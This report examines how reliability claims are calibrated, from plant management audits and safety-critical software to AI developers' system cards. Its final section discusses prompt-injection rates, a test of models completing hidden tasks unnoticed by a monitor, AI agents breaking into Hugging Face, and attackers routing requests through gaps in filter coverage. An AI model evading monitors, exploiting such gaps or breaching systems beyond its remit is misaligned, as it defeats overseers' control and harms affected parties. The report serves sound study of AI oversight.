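| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | 21% | −0.31 | 34% |
| Injuries | 0.01 | none | −0.25 | 20% |

The 33 per cent figure is based on the assumption that shutdowns varied as much relative to their mean in 2011 as in 2010. Morrow and colleagues give the same mean and standard deviation for 2011 shutdowns as for a different measure, which looks like a copying mistake.

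The result for the chemical sites is similar. The correlation with minor fires in the year after the survey, averaged over all twelve questions, was −0.15, which corresponds to 28 per cent more fires. The housekeeping question alone would give 82 per cent, but its correlation was the strongest of 144 with later incidents, so that figure is probably an overestimate.

A score one standard deviation below average therefore seems to justify a factor of about 1.3. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.03 to nearly 1.6 for shutdowns in 2011. About one site in forty scores two standard deviations below average, and if the effect multiplies, such a site's factor would be about 1.7.

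API 581's formula is steeper. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it gives a factor of 1.6 for a site one standard deviation below average, at the very top of that interval. To give 1.3, the formula would need a coefficient of about 0.011 in the exponent instead of 0.02. The factor would then range from about 0.27 to 3.7 instead of from 0.1 to 10. Even this narrower range extends well past the evidence, because its ends lie five standard deviations from the average and no study includes such sites.

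The chlorine companies' data also support cutting the correction roughly in half on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of the management factor. The two companies' factors of 0.9 and 1.7 become 0.95 and 1.3, and the ratio between them, 1.4, matches the injury records. The range from MANAGER's fifty audits would shrink from 0.5–8 to 0.7–2.8. The agreement with the nuclear data may be a coincidence, since the chlorine result rests on two companies and the nuclear result on an assumed spread of scores. Still, halving the correction looks more defensible than applying the full factor.

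Random errors in survey scores weaken the correlation between culture and failures. The weaker, uncorrected correlation is still the right one to use for prediction, because an analyst has only the imperfect score. An audit could predict better than a survey if its scores were more accurate, but the evidence for audits comes mainly from the two chlorine companies, the six European sites and the offshore study.

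The true effect could also be larger at sites with very poor safety, which the studies mostly didn't include. The chemical manufacturer had a very strong safety record, and nuclear plants are closely supervised. But where neglect is as obvious as missed valve tests, an analyst can correct the test interval directly, as in I-Risk, without a climate score.

None of these figures describes a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and this is the larger gap. Using a factor of 1.3 for a relief valve assumes that poor management affects stuck valves about as much as it affects reactor shutdowns or small fires, which nobody has shown. If it does, the factor raises one valve's PFD from 0.015 to about 0.02, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. The correction would matter more where an accident requires three safeguards to fail, since a factor of 1.3 on each makes the accident 2.2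 times as likely.

### A study that could settle it

Rosenthal and colleagues propose a case-control study, which epidemiologists use to study rare diseases. Researchers would pick 100 American facilities that had a reportable chemical accident and 100 similar ones that did not, and give both groups the same survey or audit. Accidents are rare, but this design ensures that half the sample has had one.

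The sample would be somewhat too small to detect an effect of the likely size. If a score one standard deviation worse makes an accident 1.3 times as likely, the average scores of the two groups would differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 100 facilities in each group, the study would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting that difference. It would need about 230 in each group for an 80 per cent chance. The facilities reported 1,970 accidents in five years, which is enough for the larger sample.

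But the survey would come after the accidents, so the accidents could have changed the answers. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore also suggest following the same facilities for another five years. At the average rate, 200 facilities would have only about 26 accidents in that time. Detecting a factor of 1.3 with the same 80 per cent chance would take about 900 facilities, each surveyed at the start.

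Tests of safeguards would provide an answer sooner and would measure the right quantity. According to Vinnem and colleagues, Norwegian offshore operators have reported data on their barriers since 2002, alongside the leak counts and the employee survey. If 80 installations each tested 200 safeguards a year and 1 per cent of the tests failed, there would be 800 failures in five years. If the true factor for a poor score were 1.3, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.15 to 1.5, even if the installations also differed considerably in other ways.

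The researchers would have to collect the scores before the tests and compare safeguards of the same type and test interval. They would need to allow for each installation's earlier failures, to show whether adding the score predicts failures better than that record alone. They should choose the scoring formula in advance, so that nobody can search hundreds of correlations for the few that appear predictive. Refineries that use API 581 could start by comparing their old questionnaire scores with the leaks that followed.

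## Whether the development process can support a software reliability claim

The methods described so far start from a generic failure rate or from failures that a site has recorded. A developer who has just finished a new program usually has neither. Relief valves of one type wear and corrode in similar ways, so the record of a thousand valves helps predict the reliability of the next one. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and these mistakes in the specification or the code exist from the first day in every copy. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, concludes that hardware methods are hard to apply to digital systems and that engineers have no generally accepted way to determine the failure probabilities of these systems.

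In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that software has a failure probability because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a fault or when they will arrive. Some software experts had denied this because a program that has failed once will always fail again in exactly the same circumstances. If a shutdown program mishandles one in 10,000 of the situations it meets in service, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0001. The same program may have a different PFD at a plant with a different mix of situations.

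### From good practice to a failure probability

Standards compensate for the missing failure data by regulating how developers work. Under IEC 61508, a higher SIL requires stricter practices for specifying, writing, checking and testing the software. Aviation has a similar scheme, DO-178B, which Kelly describes in a chapter of Redmill and Anderson's *Improvements in System Safety* (2008). Developers must meet 28 objectives at level D, the lowest level he lists, 57 at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A.

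To estimate a PFD from such practices, one has to assume that they leave few faults in the program, that a program with few faults rarely fails, and that one can estimate how rarely.

Careful work plausibly leaves fewer faults, but the evidence is limited. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. They complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that developers have "proved" turns out to be false. The American nuclear industry points to a review of software platforms developed to SIL 3, which found no common-cause software failure in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation. If the record is complete, the rate of such failures is probably below 2 per billion hours, which is impressive. But the review has no comparison group of platforms developed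 less strictly, so it can't show how much the SIL 3 practices contributed. It also covers only the platforms, not the application software that each plant runs on them.

Even a perfect record gives only moderate confidence in a developer's next program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. Someone who started with no opinion about the method should expect the next use to succeed with probability

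(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes the formula gives 92 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes 98 successes. The formula also assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. For example, a company that has built automatic landing software for aircraft may or may not be good at building flight control software.

The second assumption, that few faults mean few failures, is weaker than it sounds because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A program with a hundred such faults would fail about once in 50 years, while a program with a single fault that causes a failure every year would fail fifty times as often. A review could therefore remove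 ninety of the rare faults and barely improve the program's reliability if it missed one that causes frequent failures.

The third assumption, that one can put a number on the failures, has the least support. DO-178B itself states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate. A failure that could destroy an aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and software that could cause such a failure must meet level A. Kelly warns that engineers still find it hard not to read level A as proof of the one-in-a-billion figure. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the users of IEC 61508 hadn't agreed on what a SIL lets them claim.

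Their explanation is that good practice, such as reviews and proofs, aims to remove every fault, so a clean result makes it more likely that the program has none. It doesn't indicate how often a fault that everyone missed would cause a failure. Good practice can therefore support a probability that the software is perfect, but not a particular probability of failure on demand (PFD), such as 0.001.

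### Why testing alone can't fill the gap

Developers can measure a program's probability of failure on demand (PFD) directly by testing the finished program. If the PFD is p, the probability that the program passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 0.0001, this probability must be at most 1 per cent at p = 0.0001, which takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives this figure and about 7,000 tests for 50 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 0.001, about 4,600 tests are enough, while 0.00001 takes about 460,000.

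At ten minutes each, 46,000 tests take 320 days. The program must also be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. With a true PFD of 0.00005, half the claimed value, it would pass all the tests only one time in ten. For an 80 per cent chance, its PFD would have to be about a twentieth of the claimed value. After a failure, the developer has to correct the program and test the new version, because the correction may have introduced another fault.

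Testing and repairing software also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for one military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total test time grew almost twelvefold.

Reliability is harder still to demonstrate for software that runs continuously. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, they would first need to see a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Anyone who claims that level of reliability after a few thousand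 hours of testing must have believed in it almost as strongly before the testing.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. ONR's inspectors should check that the test situations occur in the same proportions as in service, that every test starts from the same state, and that the tested configuration is the one the plant will use. Testers also need a way to judge correctly whether the program passed each test, which can be difficult when its outputs are complex. Faster computers have made long test runs more feasible since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that, as a result, doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results had become more important than the number of tests.

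Some engineers reject such calculations. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners fear that demanding a probability wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. These practitioners would require better practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that one can't tell which practices are better without asking how often the resulting systems fail. This seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate can be trusted.

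### Claiming less than one believes

Britain faced this problem in the early 1990s, when it licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The station's main protection system ran on software and was supposed to have a PFD of 0.0001. Nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because the station had a simpler hardware system as a backup. The regulators accepted this weaker claim. After licensing, extensive tests supported 0.001 with high confidence.

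Bishop and colleagues recall that some people at the time seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 0.0001, they could safely treat 0.001 as true. Bishop's group worked out when such reasoning is valid.

Suppose an expert believes, with doubt x, that the PFD is no higher than y. If the expert says nothing more, the worst case is a PFD of exactly y if the claim is right and 1 if it is wrong. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is then

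(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 99 per cent confidence in a PFD of 0.00001, this comes to about 0.01. The result can never be lower than the doubt, however low the claimed PFD. An expert who concluded that 0.001 must be safe would be too optimistic by a factor of ten. To rely on 0.001 because of a claim of 0.0001, the expert's doubt must be no more than 0.0009, which means about 99.91 per cent confidence. If that confidence came only from the developer's record, the formula for past successes would require about 1,100 earlier programs, all of which had met the claim.

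Bishop and colleagues accept that this bound is too harsh to be useful by itself. But it improves quickly with testing, because a program that always fails can't pass even one test. The table shows their worst-case PFDs for a claim of 0.0005:

| Tests without a failure | 90% confident in the claim beforehand | 99% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
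| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

After 50 tests, the possibility most damaging to the claim is that the program has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.02. Such a program would be much less reliable than claimed but would still pass all 50 tests more than a third of the time.

The table suggests that an audit of the developer is better used to adjust confidence in the claimed PFD than to multiply the PFD by a management factor. If an audit finds that the team skipped some of its code reviews, that is a reason to be less sure of the claim, but not to think that the PFD is twice the claimed value. If confidence in a PFD of 0.0001 falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the worst-case figure rises about ninefold, from 0.0011 to 0.0101. If a good audit raises confidence in the claim of 0.0005 from 90 to 99 per cent, the worst-case figure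 falls by about 90 per cent before any tests, by more than half after 50 tests, and by only 6 per cent after 1,000.

But a single audit can hardly raise confidence that much. To raise it from 90 to 99 per cent, a pass must be eleven times as likely for a program that meets the claim as for one that doesn't. If auditors pass every program that meets the claim and catch 70 per cent of those that don't, the ratio is only 3.3, and confidence rises to 97 per cent. Using an audit to adjust confidence is more logical than using it to scale a PFD, but hardly anyone measures the real detection rate, as with audits of plants, so the size of the adjustment is still largely a judgement.

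### When the software may be perfect

However many tests the program passes, the worst-case figure never falls below the original claim of 0.0005. This is because the calculation assumes that a program which meets the claim only just meets it. Bishop and colleagues relax this assumption for experts who think that the software may have no faults at all. With 99 per cent confidence in the claim and 1,000 tests passed, the worst-case PFD depends on the initial probability of perfection:

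| Initial probability of no faults | Worst-case PFD after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00050 |
| 10% | 0.00042 |
| 50% | 0.00019 |
| 90% | 0.00003 |

Evidence about the development process bears on whether the developers removed every fault, and so on the probability that the program is perfect. Bishop and colleagues think experts can more easily judge whether a simple, carefully checked program has no faults than whether a complicated one has a PFD below some tiny number. Testing adds little to this judgement. In their conservative calculation, 1,000 passed tests raise a 50 per cent probability of perfection to only 62 per cent. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop this approach for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", which large programs rarely are.

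The worst-case figure also needs care when two programs protect the same plant. If there is 99 per cent confidence that each program has a PFD of 0.0001 or better, the worst-case figure for each is 0.0101, and multiplying the two figures gives a probability of about 0.0001 that both programs fail. But if one team wrote both programs, the reason for doubting one may apply to the other. In the worst case, the two claims are either both right or both wrong, and the probability that both programs fail is about 0.01, a hundred times the multiplied figure.

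### Combining process and test evidence

Assessors usually have several kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar systems, an assessment of the development process, test results and expert opinion. Littlewood and Wright, in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, observe that assessors often weigh these informally, and propose a formal model instead. A Bayesian network can also combine the evidence, with one arrow from process quality to program quality and another from the program to the test results.

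An invented example shows what such a network can add. Suppose a program is either sound, with a PFD of 0.00005, or faulty, with a PFD of 0.002. A good process produces a faulty program 5 per cent of the time and a poor process 40 per cent of the time. The last row allows for a 2 per cent chance that the tests are so badly designed that every program passes them:

| Evidence from tests | Average PFD, good process | Average PFD, poor process |
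|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00015 | 0.00083 |
| 1,000 passed | 0.00006 | 0.00022 |
| 10,000 passed | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 passed, but the tests may be useless | 0.00005 | 0.00009 |

As with the emergency pump, the starting estimate hardly matters after enough valid tests. If the tests might not be valid, a poor process still nearly doubles the estimate, and running more tests of the same kind can't remove the difference. An audit of the development process is therefore still useful after extensive testing, provided its findings don't depend on the same test equipment.

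The network's conclusions depend on the 5 and 40 per cent figures, which come from judgement. Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest gain from combining evidence, because a successful process justifies only a moderately strong prior and feasible testing adds only a limited amount. In their view, a network makes the reasoning easier to check but can't produce confidence in a failure rate as low as one per billion hours.

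### Limits that regulators set

ONR doesn't calculate a discount for each developer. It limits what a plant's licensee may claim for a computer-based system. Without a sound justification, the PFD should be no better than about 0.3. To claim more, the licensee has to show that the developers worked to a high standard throughout, and people independent of the supplier have to examine the finished product. The limits then depend on how important the system is to safety:

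| Safety class | Practices ONR initially expects | PFD it initially accepts | Best PFD with a stronger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In each class, a developer can initially claim only the weakest PFD in the SIL band whose practices it follows. For example, following SIL 4 practices supports a claim of 0.0001, although the band extends to 0.00001. For a claim of 0.01 in class 3, ONR suggests applying all the relevant SIL 1 practices rigorously and adding some from SIL 2.

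ONR also treats faults as evidence about the process. If the independent checkers find many, the licensee must have them corrected, re-examine how the developers worked in case they made similar mistakes elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence. This is close to the idea that an audit should change confidence in a reliability claim without scaling the claimed figure.

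Other rules limit how far licensees can multiply claims. Multiplying the PFDs of three control systems at 0.3 each gives 0.027, but ONR would normally accept no better than about 0.1 for the combination. Where a plant needs a PFD below 0.0001, ONR expects the second safeguard to be a simple hardware system, because researchers still can't show that two complex programs fail independently. It may accept two different computer-based systems after a special assessment. At Sizewell B, PFDs of 0.001 for the software and 0.0001 for the hardware gave a combined PFD of one in ten million.

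The limit of 0.0001 is a judgement about current techniques, and ONR would consider a better figure if the techniques improved. Other authors often credit Littlewood and Strigini with such limits, but in 2011 the two denied having proposed any. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a protection system with a few lines of code and to a national air traffic control system. The British defence ministry once tied the best permissible claim to the SIL. Kelly, in Redmill and Anderson's collection, finds the idea defensible but the numbers hard to justify, because hardly anyone knows how development practices relate to failure rates.

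A fixed limit has the advantage that a developer can't change it by improving its paperwork, as it can with a score. The limit prevents the most extreme claims but doesn't make the rest calibrated, since a program with a permitted PFD claim of 0.001 may still fail once in a hundred demands. NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, avoids converting scores into probabilities. Its guidance is to compare a system's scores with benchmarks that rise with the risk reduction required, to check that the developers worked rigorously enough. This comparison can justify rejecting a system, but a plant's risk study still needs a PFD from another source.

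## Whether audits can calibrate an AI developer's stated reliability

A nuclear licensee has to justify to ONR the failure probability it claims for its software, but AI developers largely decide for themselves how reliable to say their safeguards are. They publish these claims in a system card, a document that describes how they tested a new model. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering out such requests, and monitoring what the model does. Outside assessors have only recently begun to work inside these companies, and nobody seems to have compared the assessors' findings with how often the safeguards fail.

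### Rates and verdicts in system cards

Some of the stated figures resemble PFD. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with the new model. The share that succeeded, which is the model's failure rate, therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18.

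A PFD of 0.0021 would put a relief valve in SIL 2, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 19 per cent in 100 attempts and 88 per cent in 1,000. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in another test, which the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts.

Percentages close to 100 can hide large differences in failure rates. For example, *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84 per cent of clearly harmful requests. This is 1.4 percentage points lower than the figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but it means the newer model failed nearly three times as often.

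Other statements describe risk in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from very low to low. It did so because incidents in its cyber evaluations had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

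This change resembles the corrections risk analysts make after a bad audit, since the incidents raised the estimate without refuting the argument behind it. But neither rating has a number, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic's estimate rose by a factor of 1.3 or 10.

### Which statements anyone could score

An outsider needs a stated number, a definition of failure and enough trials to check calibration. Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 includes a figure that could be checked this way. It reported that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent of harmful requests, with a margin of 0.29 percentage points. If new tests of the same kind kept giving results well outside such margins, the stated figures would be miscalibrated.

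Anthropic's newer card contains similar figures for monitoring. In a test called LinuxArena, one model tries to complete a hidden task while another watches for suspicious behaviour. Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in 13.9 per cent of attempts when it could reason before acting and in 22 per cent when it couldn't.

| Statement | What an outsider would need | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| 98.76% of responses to harmful requests are harmless | A fresh sample of similar requests | Yes |
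| 99.79% of prompt injections fail | New attacks of the same kind | Yes, for those attacks |
| 13.9% or 22% of hidden tasks succeed unnoticed | Access to the model and its monitor | Yes, for that monitor |
| Getting round the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult" | A definition, such as hours of expert work | Not as it stands |
| The risk of catastrophe is "low" | A probability, a period and a very long record | No |

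The verbal ratings would be hard to check even with numbers attached. Suppose "low" meant a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year and "very low" meant 0.1 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 90 per cent under the first rating and 99 per cent under the second, so that record would be only weak evidence about which rating was right. Forecasts of smaller and more frequent events, such as the number of serious safeguard failures in the next six months, would be easier to score.

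Measured rates also depend on test conditions. OpenAI built some of Astra's main safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and ran them without the additional safeguards that its public products have. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, because these account for most use, but capabilities at the highest.

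A second test under other conditions can therefore give a different figure even if the developer made no mistake. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz compares OpenAI's score of 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking with a score for the same model in one of Anthropic's system cards. He considers OpenAI's figure far too high for a realistic test. He may be right, but the companies used different tests, so the comparison can't show that OpenAI's figure is miscalibrated.

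### A filter that is off for 2 per cent of traffic

Suppose a developer states that a filter misses 1 per cent of harmful requests. The figure is correct when the filter runs as tested, but the filter is off or misconfigured for 2 per cent of traffic and catches nothing there. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the true miss rate is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0298

or about 3 per cent. The table shows what happens if the developer improves the filter or reduces the gap in its coverage:

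| Miss rate when the filter runs | Share of traffic it doesn't cover | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Halving the gap helps slightly more than making the filter ten times better. A fixed management factor can't represent the gap's effect, because the true miss rate is three times the stated one in the first row, 21 times in the second and about 200 times in the third, although the gap is the same. An auditor should therefore measure the gap and add it to the calculation, as I-Risk does when it puts a plant's real test interval into the formula for a relief valve.

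Auditors could measure the gap by checking whether the filter processed each request in a random sample. If the filter processed all 3,000 requests in a sample, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all requests bypass it. The sample has to come from a separate record, such as billing data, because a request that bypassed the filter may not appear in the filter's own log.

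Auditors also need past records. A 2 per cent gap could mean that the filter was off everywhere for one week in the year. Auditors who watched only live traffic for six weeks would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing any of the outage.

An audit can also check which parts of a safeguard the stated 1 per cent covers. Anthropic's cyber safeguards have two stages. The first is a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. If each stage catches 99.5 per cent of the harmful requests it receives, together they miss about 1 per cent. A developer that had tested only the second stage would state a miss rate of 0.5 per cent.

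A developer's stated miss rate can be too low even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a filter on the same 1,000 harmful requests and publishes the best result. If every version has a true miss rate of 1 per cent, the best will miss five or six requests on average, so the developer will state a rate of roughly 0.55 per cent. Auditors can ask how many versions the developer compared, but only a test on new requests can correct the figure.

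An audit is even less informative about new attacks. Suppose someone finds a wording that always gets past the filter, and one in ten harmful requests soon uses it. The miss rate for covered traffic rises from 1 to about 11 per cent, while everything the auditors checked stays the same. OpenAI partly addresses this in some tests, where half the prompts are written by an automated attacker that was not used in training. These tests show whether the model can resist unfamiliar attacks, but human attackers may still find methods that no program has tried.

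Attackers may also look for the gap in filtering. If 20 per cent of harmful requests go through the 2 per cent of traffic without a working filter, the overall miss rate is about 21 per cent. Auditors who measure the gap as a share of all traffic could seriously underestimate its importance.

### Set-up failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the safeguards were good enough but didn't cover the work the agents were doing when they attacked. But this is OpenAI's own judgement, and a safeguard that stops a known attack in testing may not stop a new one.

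Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations between July and September 2026. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on health evaluations after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluations. That error affected a published result rather than a safeguard, but it shows that an ordinary procedural mistake can make a stated figure wrong.

These disclosures are good evidence that set-up failures happen, but they don't show how often, because nobody has published the number of evaluations that the developers set up correctly. A developer that searches its records carefully will also find more errors than one that doesn't look. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the Hugging Face breach prompted a wave of similar admissions, so the number of disclosures may partly reflect more searching or greater openness.

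The incidents do support auditing how a developer works as well as testing its finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on procedures, controls and norms as on the model. One example is whether a company's monitors cover everywhere it uses the model. Apollo, which evaluates AI models and sells monitoring software, adds that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

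### What outside assessors may examine

Some reviews of AI developers already use the same kinds of evidence as a management audit. In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in 2026, covers Anthropic's judgement about models that could automate research. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

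Anthropic has since widened this access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the arrangement. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

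Customer data remain off limits to METR, but Anthropic could provide counts of filtered and unfiltered requests without their contents. METR could use these counts to measure a gap in a filter's coverage, though it would have to trust them or find another way to check them.

OpenAI announced a narrower programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose work bears on its stated figures in different ways:

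| Assessor | What it will examine | Use for checking a stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Could reveal behaviour that monitors miss |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mostly indirect |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the strength of its monitors | Could measure how often monitors fail |
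| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Could show whether the tests behind a figure are sound |

Transluce's project comes closest to auditing how OpenAI produces its figures. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI to see how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). Finding that a test misses a kind of deception would be a good reason to distrust the resulting rate, but getting the correct rate would require a better test.

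Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It has also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because a report of no problems means little unless readers know where the assessors were allowed to look.

Assessors' access to OpenAI is considerably limited. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve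 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments.

Restrictions on publication can weaken an audit further. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

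Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a filter is off for one product, but the relevant records are outside the agreed scope. STATAS auditors could use what a fitter told them when rating a plant, while Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. In the earlier example, a clean audit lowered the probability of a serious weakness from 20 to 7 per cent. If the auditors couldn't publish half of what they found, and readers couldn't tell when this had happened, a clean report would lower it only to 14 per cent.

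The purpose of an assessment also matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way "to confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims, but Leveson warned analysts against setting out to confirm that a system is safe. The November announcement is better in this respect because OpenAI now says it wants the assessors to find failures it may not have anticipated.

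None of these programmes appears to propose a management factor for AI. Apollo will instead examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards. OpenAI presents the assessments as a complement to its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A bad finding would then reduce confidence in a claim rather than multiply a rate, much as in Bishop and colleagues' conservative method for ordinary software. This approach seems to suit most of the planned work, though a measured coverage gap can go directly into the miss rate.

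Several American AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the developers still choose who assesses them. SB 315 in Illinois and California's registry of AI auditors would bring audits under state law. A registry can help identify qualified auditors, but readers could compare their findings across developers only if the auditors used a common scale.

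### Ratings of developers and accounts from staff

Independent ratings already cover several developers, but they may be a poor substitute for an audit score. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, bases its safety ratings partly on a survey of the companies. In the published responses (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI reported that outside groups, including METR and Apollo, had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. This answer shows that testing took place, but a rating that rewards it may not depend on what the testers found.

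Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on disclosing how it acquires training data, although OpenAI had published a general description of its sources. The score seems reasonable as a measure of disclosure. But a developer could earn full marks for reporting that its filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, while a secretive developer might have a better filter. Someone would have to test whether openness predicts accurate figures.

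Evidence about safety culture is even less systematic. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

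These accounts are serious, and fear of talking to evaluators would make any audit less reliable. But the accounts can't serve as a culture score, because dismissed employees and a state's lawyers don't provide a random sample of what staff think, and critics have more material about companies that attract more attention. Open letters and resignations have the same problem.

A staff survey could be more informative if an independent body asked the same questions at several developers. The survey could include a question on whether employees can delay a release when a safeguard fails a test. But surveys in other industries justified only modest corrections to reliability estimates, and workers at a developer involved in a lawsuit may answer differently from those elsewhere.

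### The missing study

To find out whether audits can correct stated figures, researchers need pairs of rates. For each safeguard, they would record the failure rate that the developer states, then have someone independent measure it under the same conditions. They could fit the model

log(measured rate / stated rate) = a + b × audit score + error

If a developer states 1 per cent and the independent test finds 3 per cent, the ratio is 3 and its base-10 logarithm is 0.48. If the scores are centred on zero, a shows how optimistic developers are on average. The coefficient b shows whether developers with better audits state more accurate figures.

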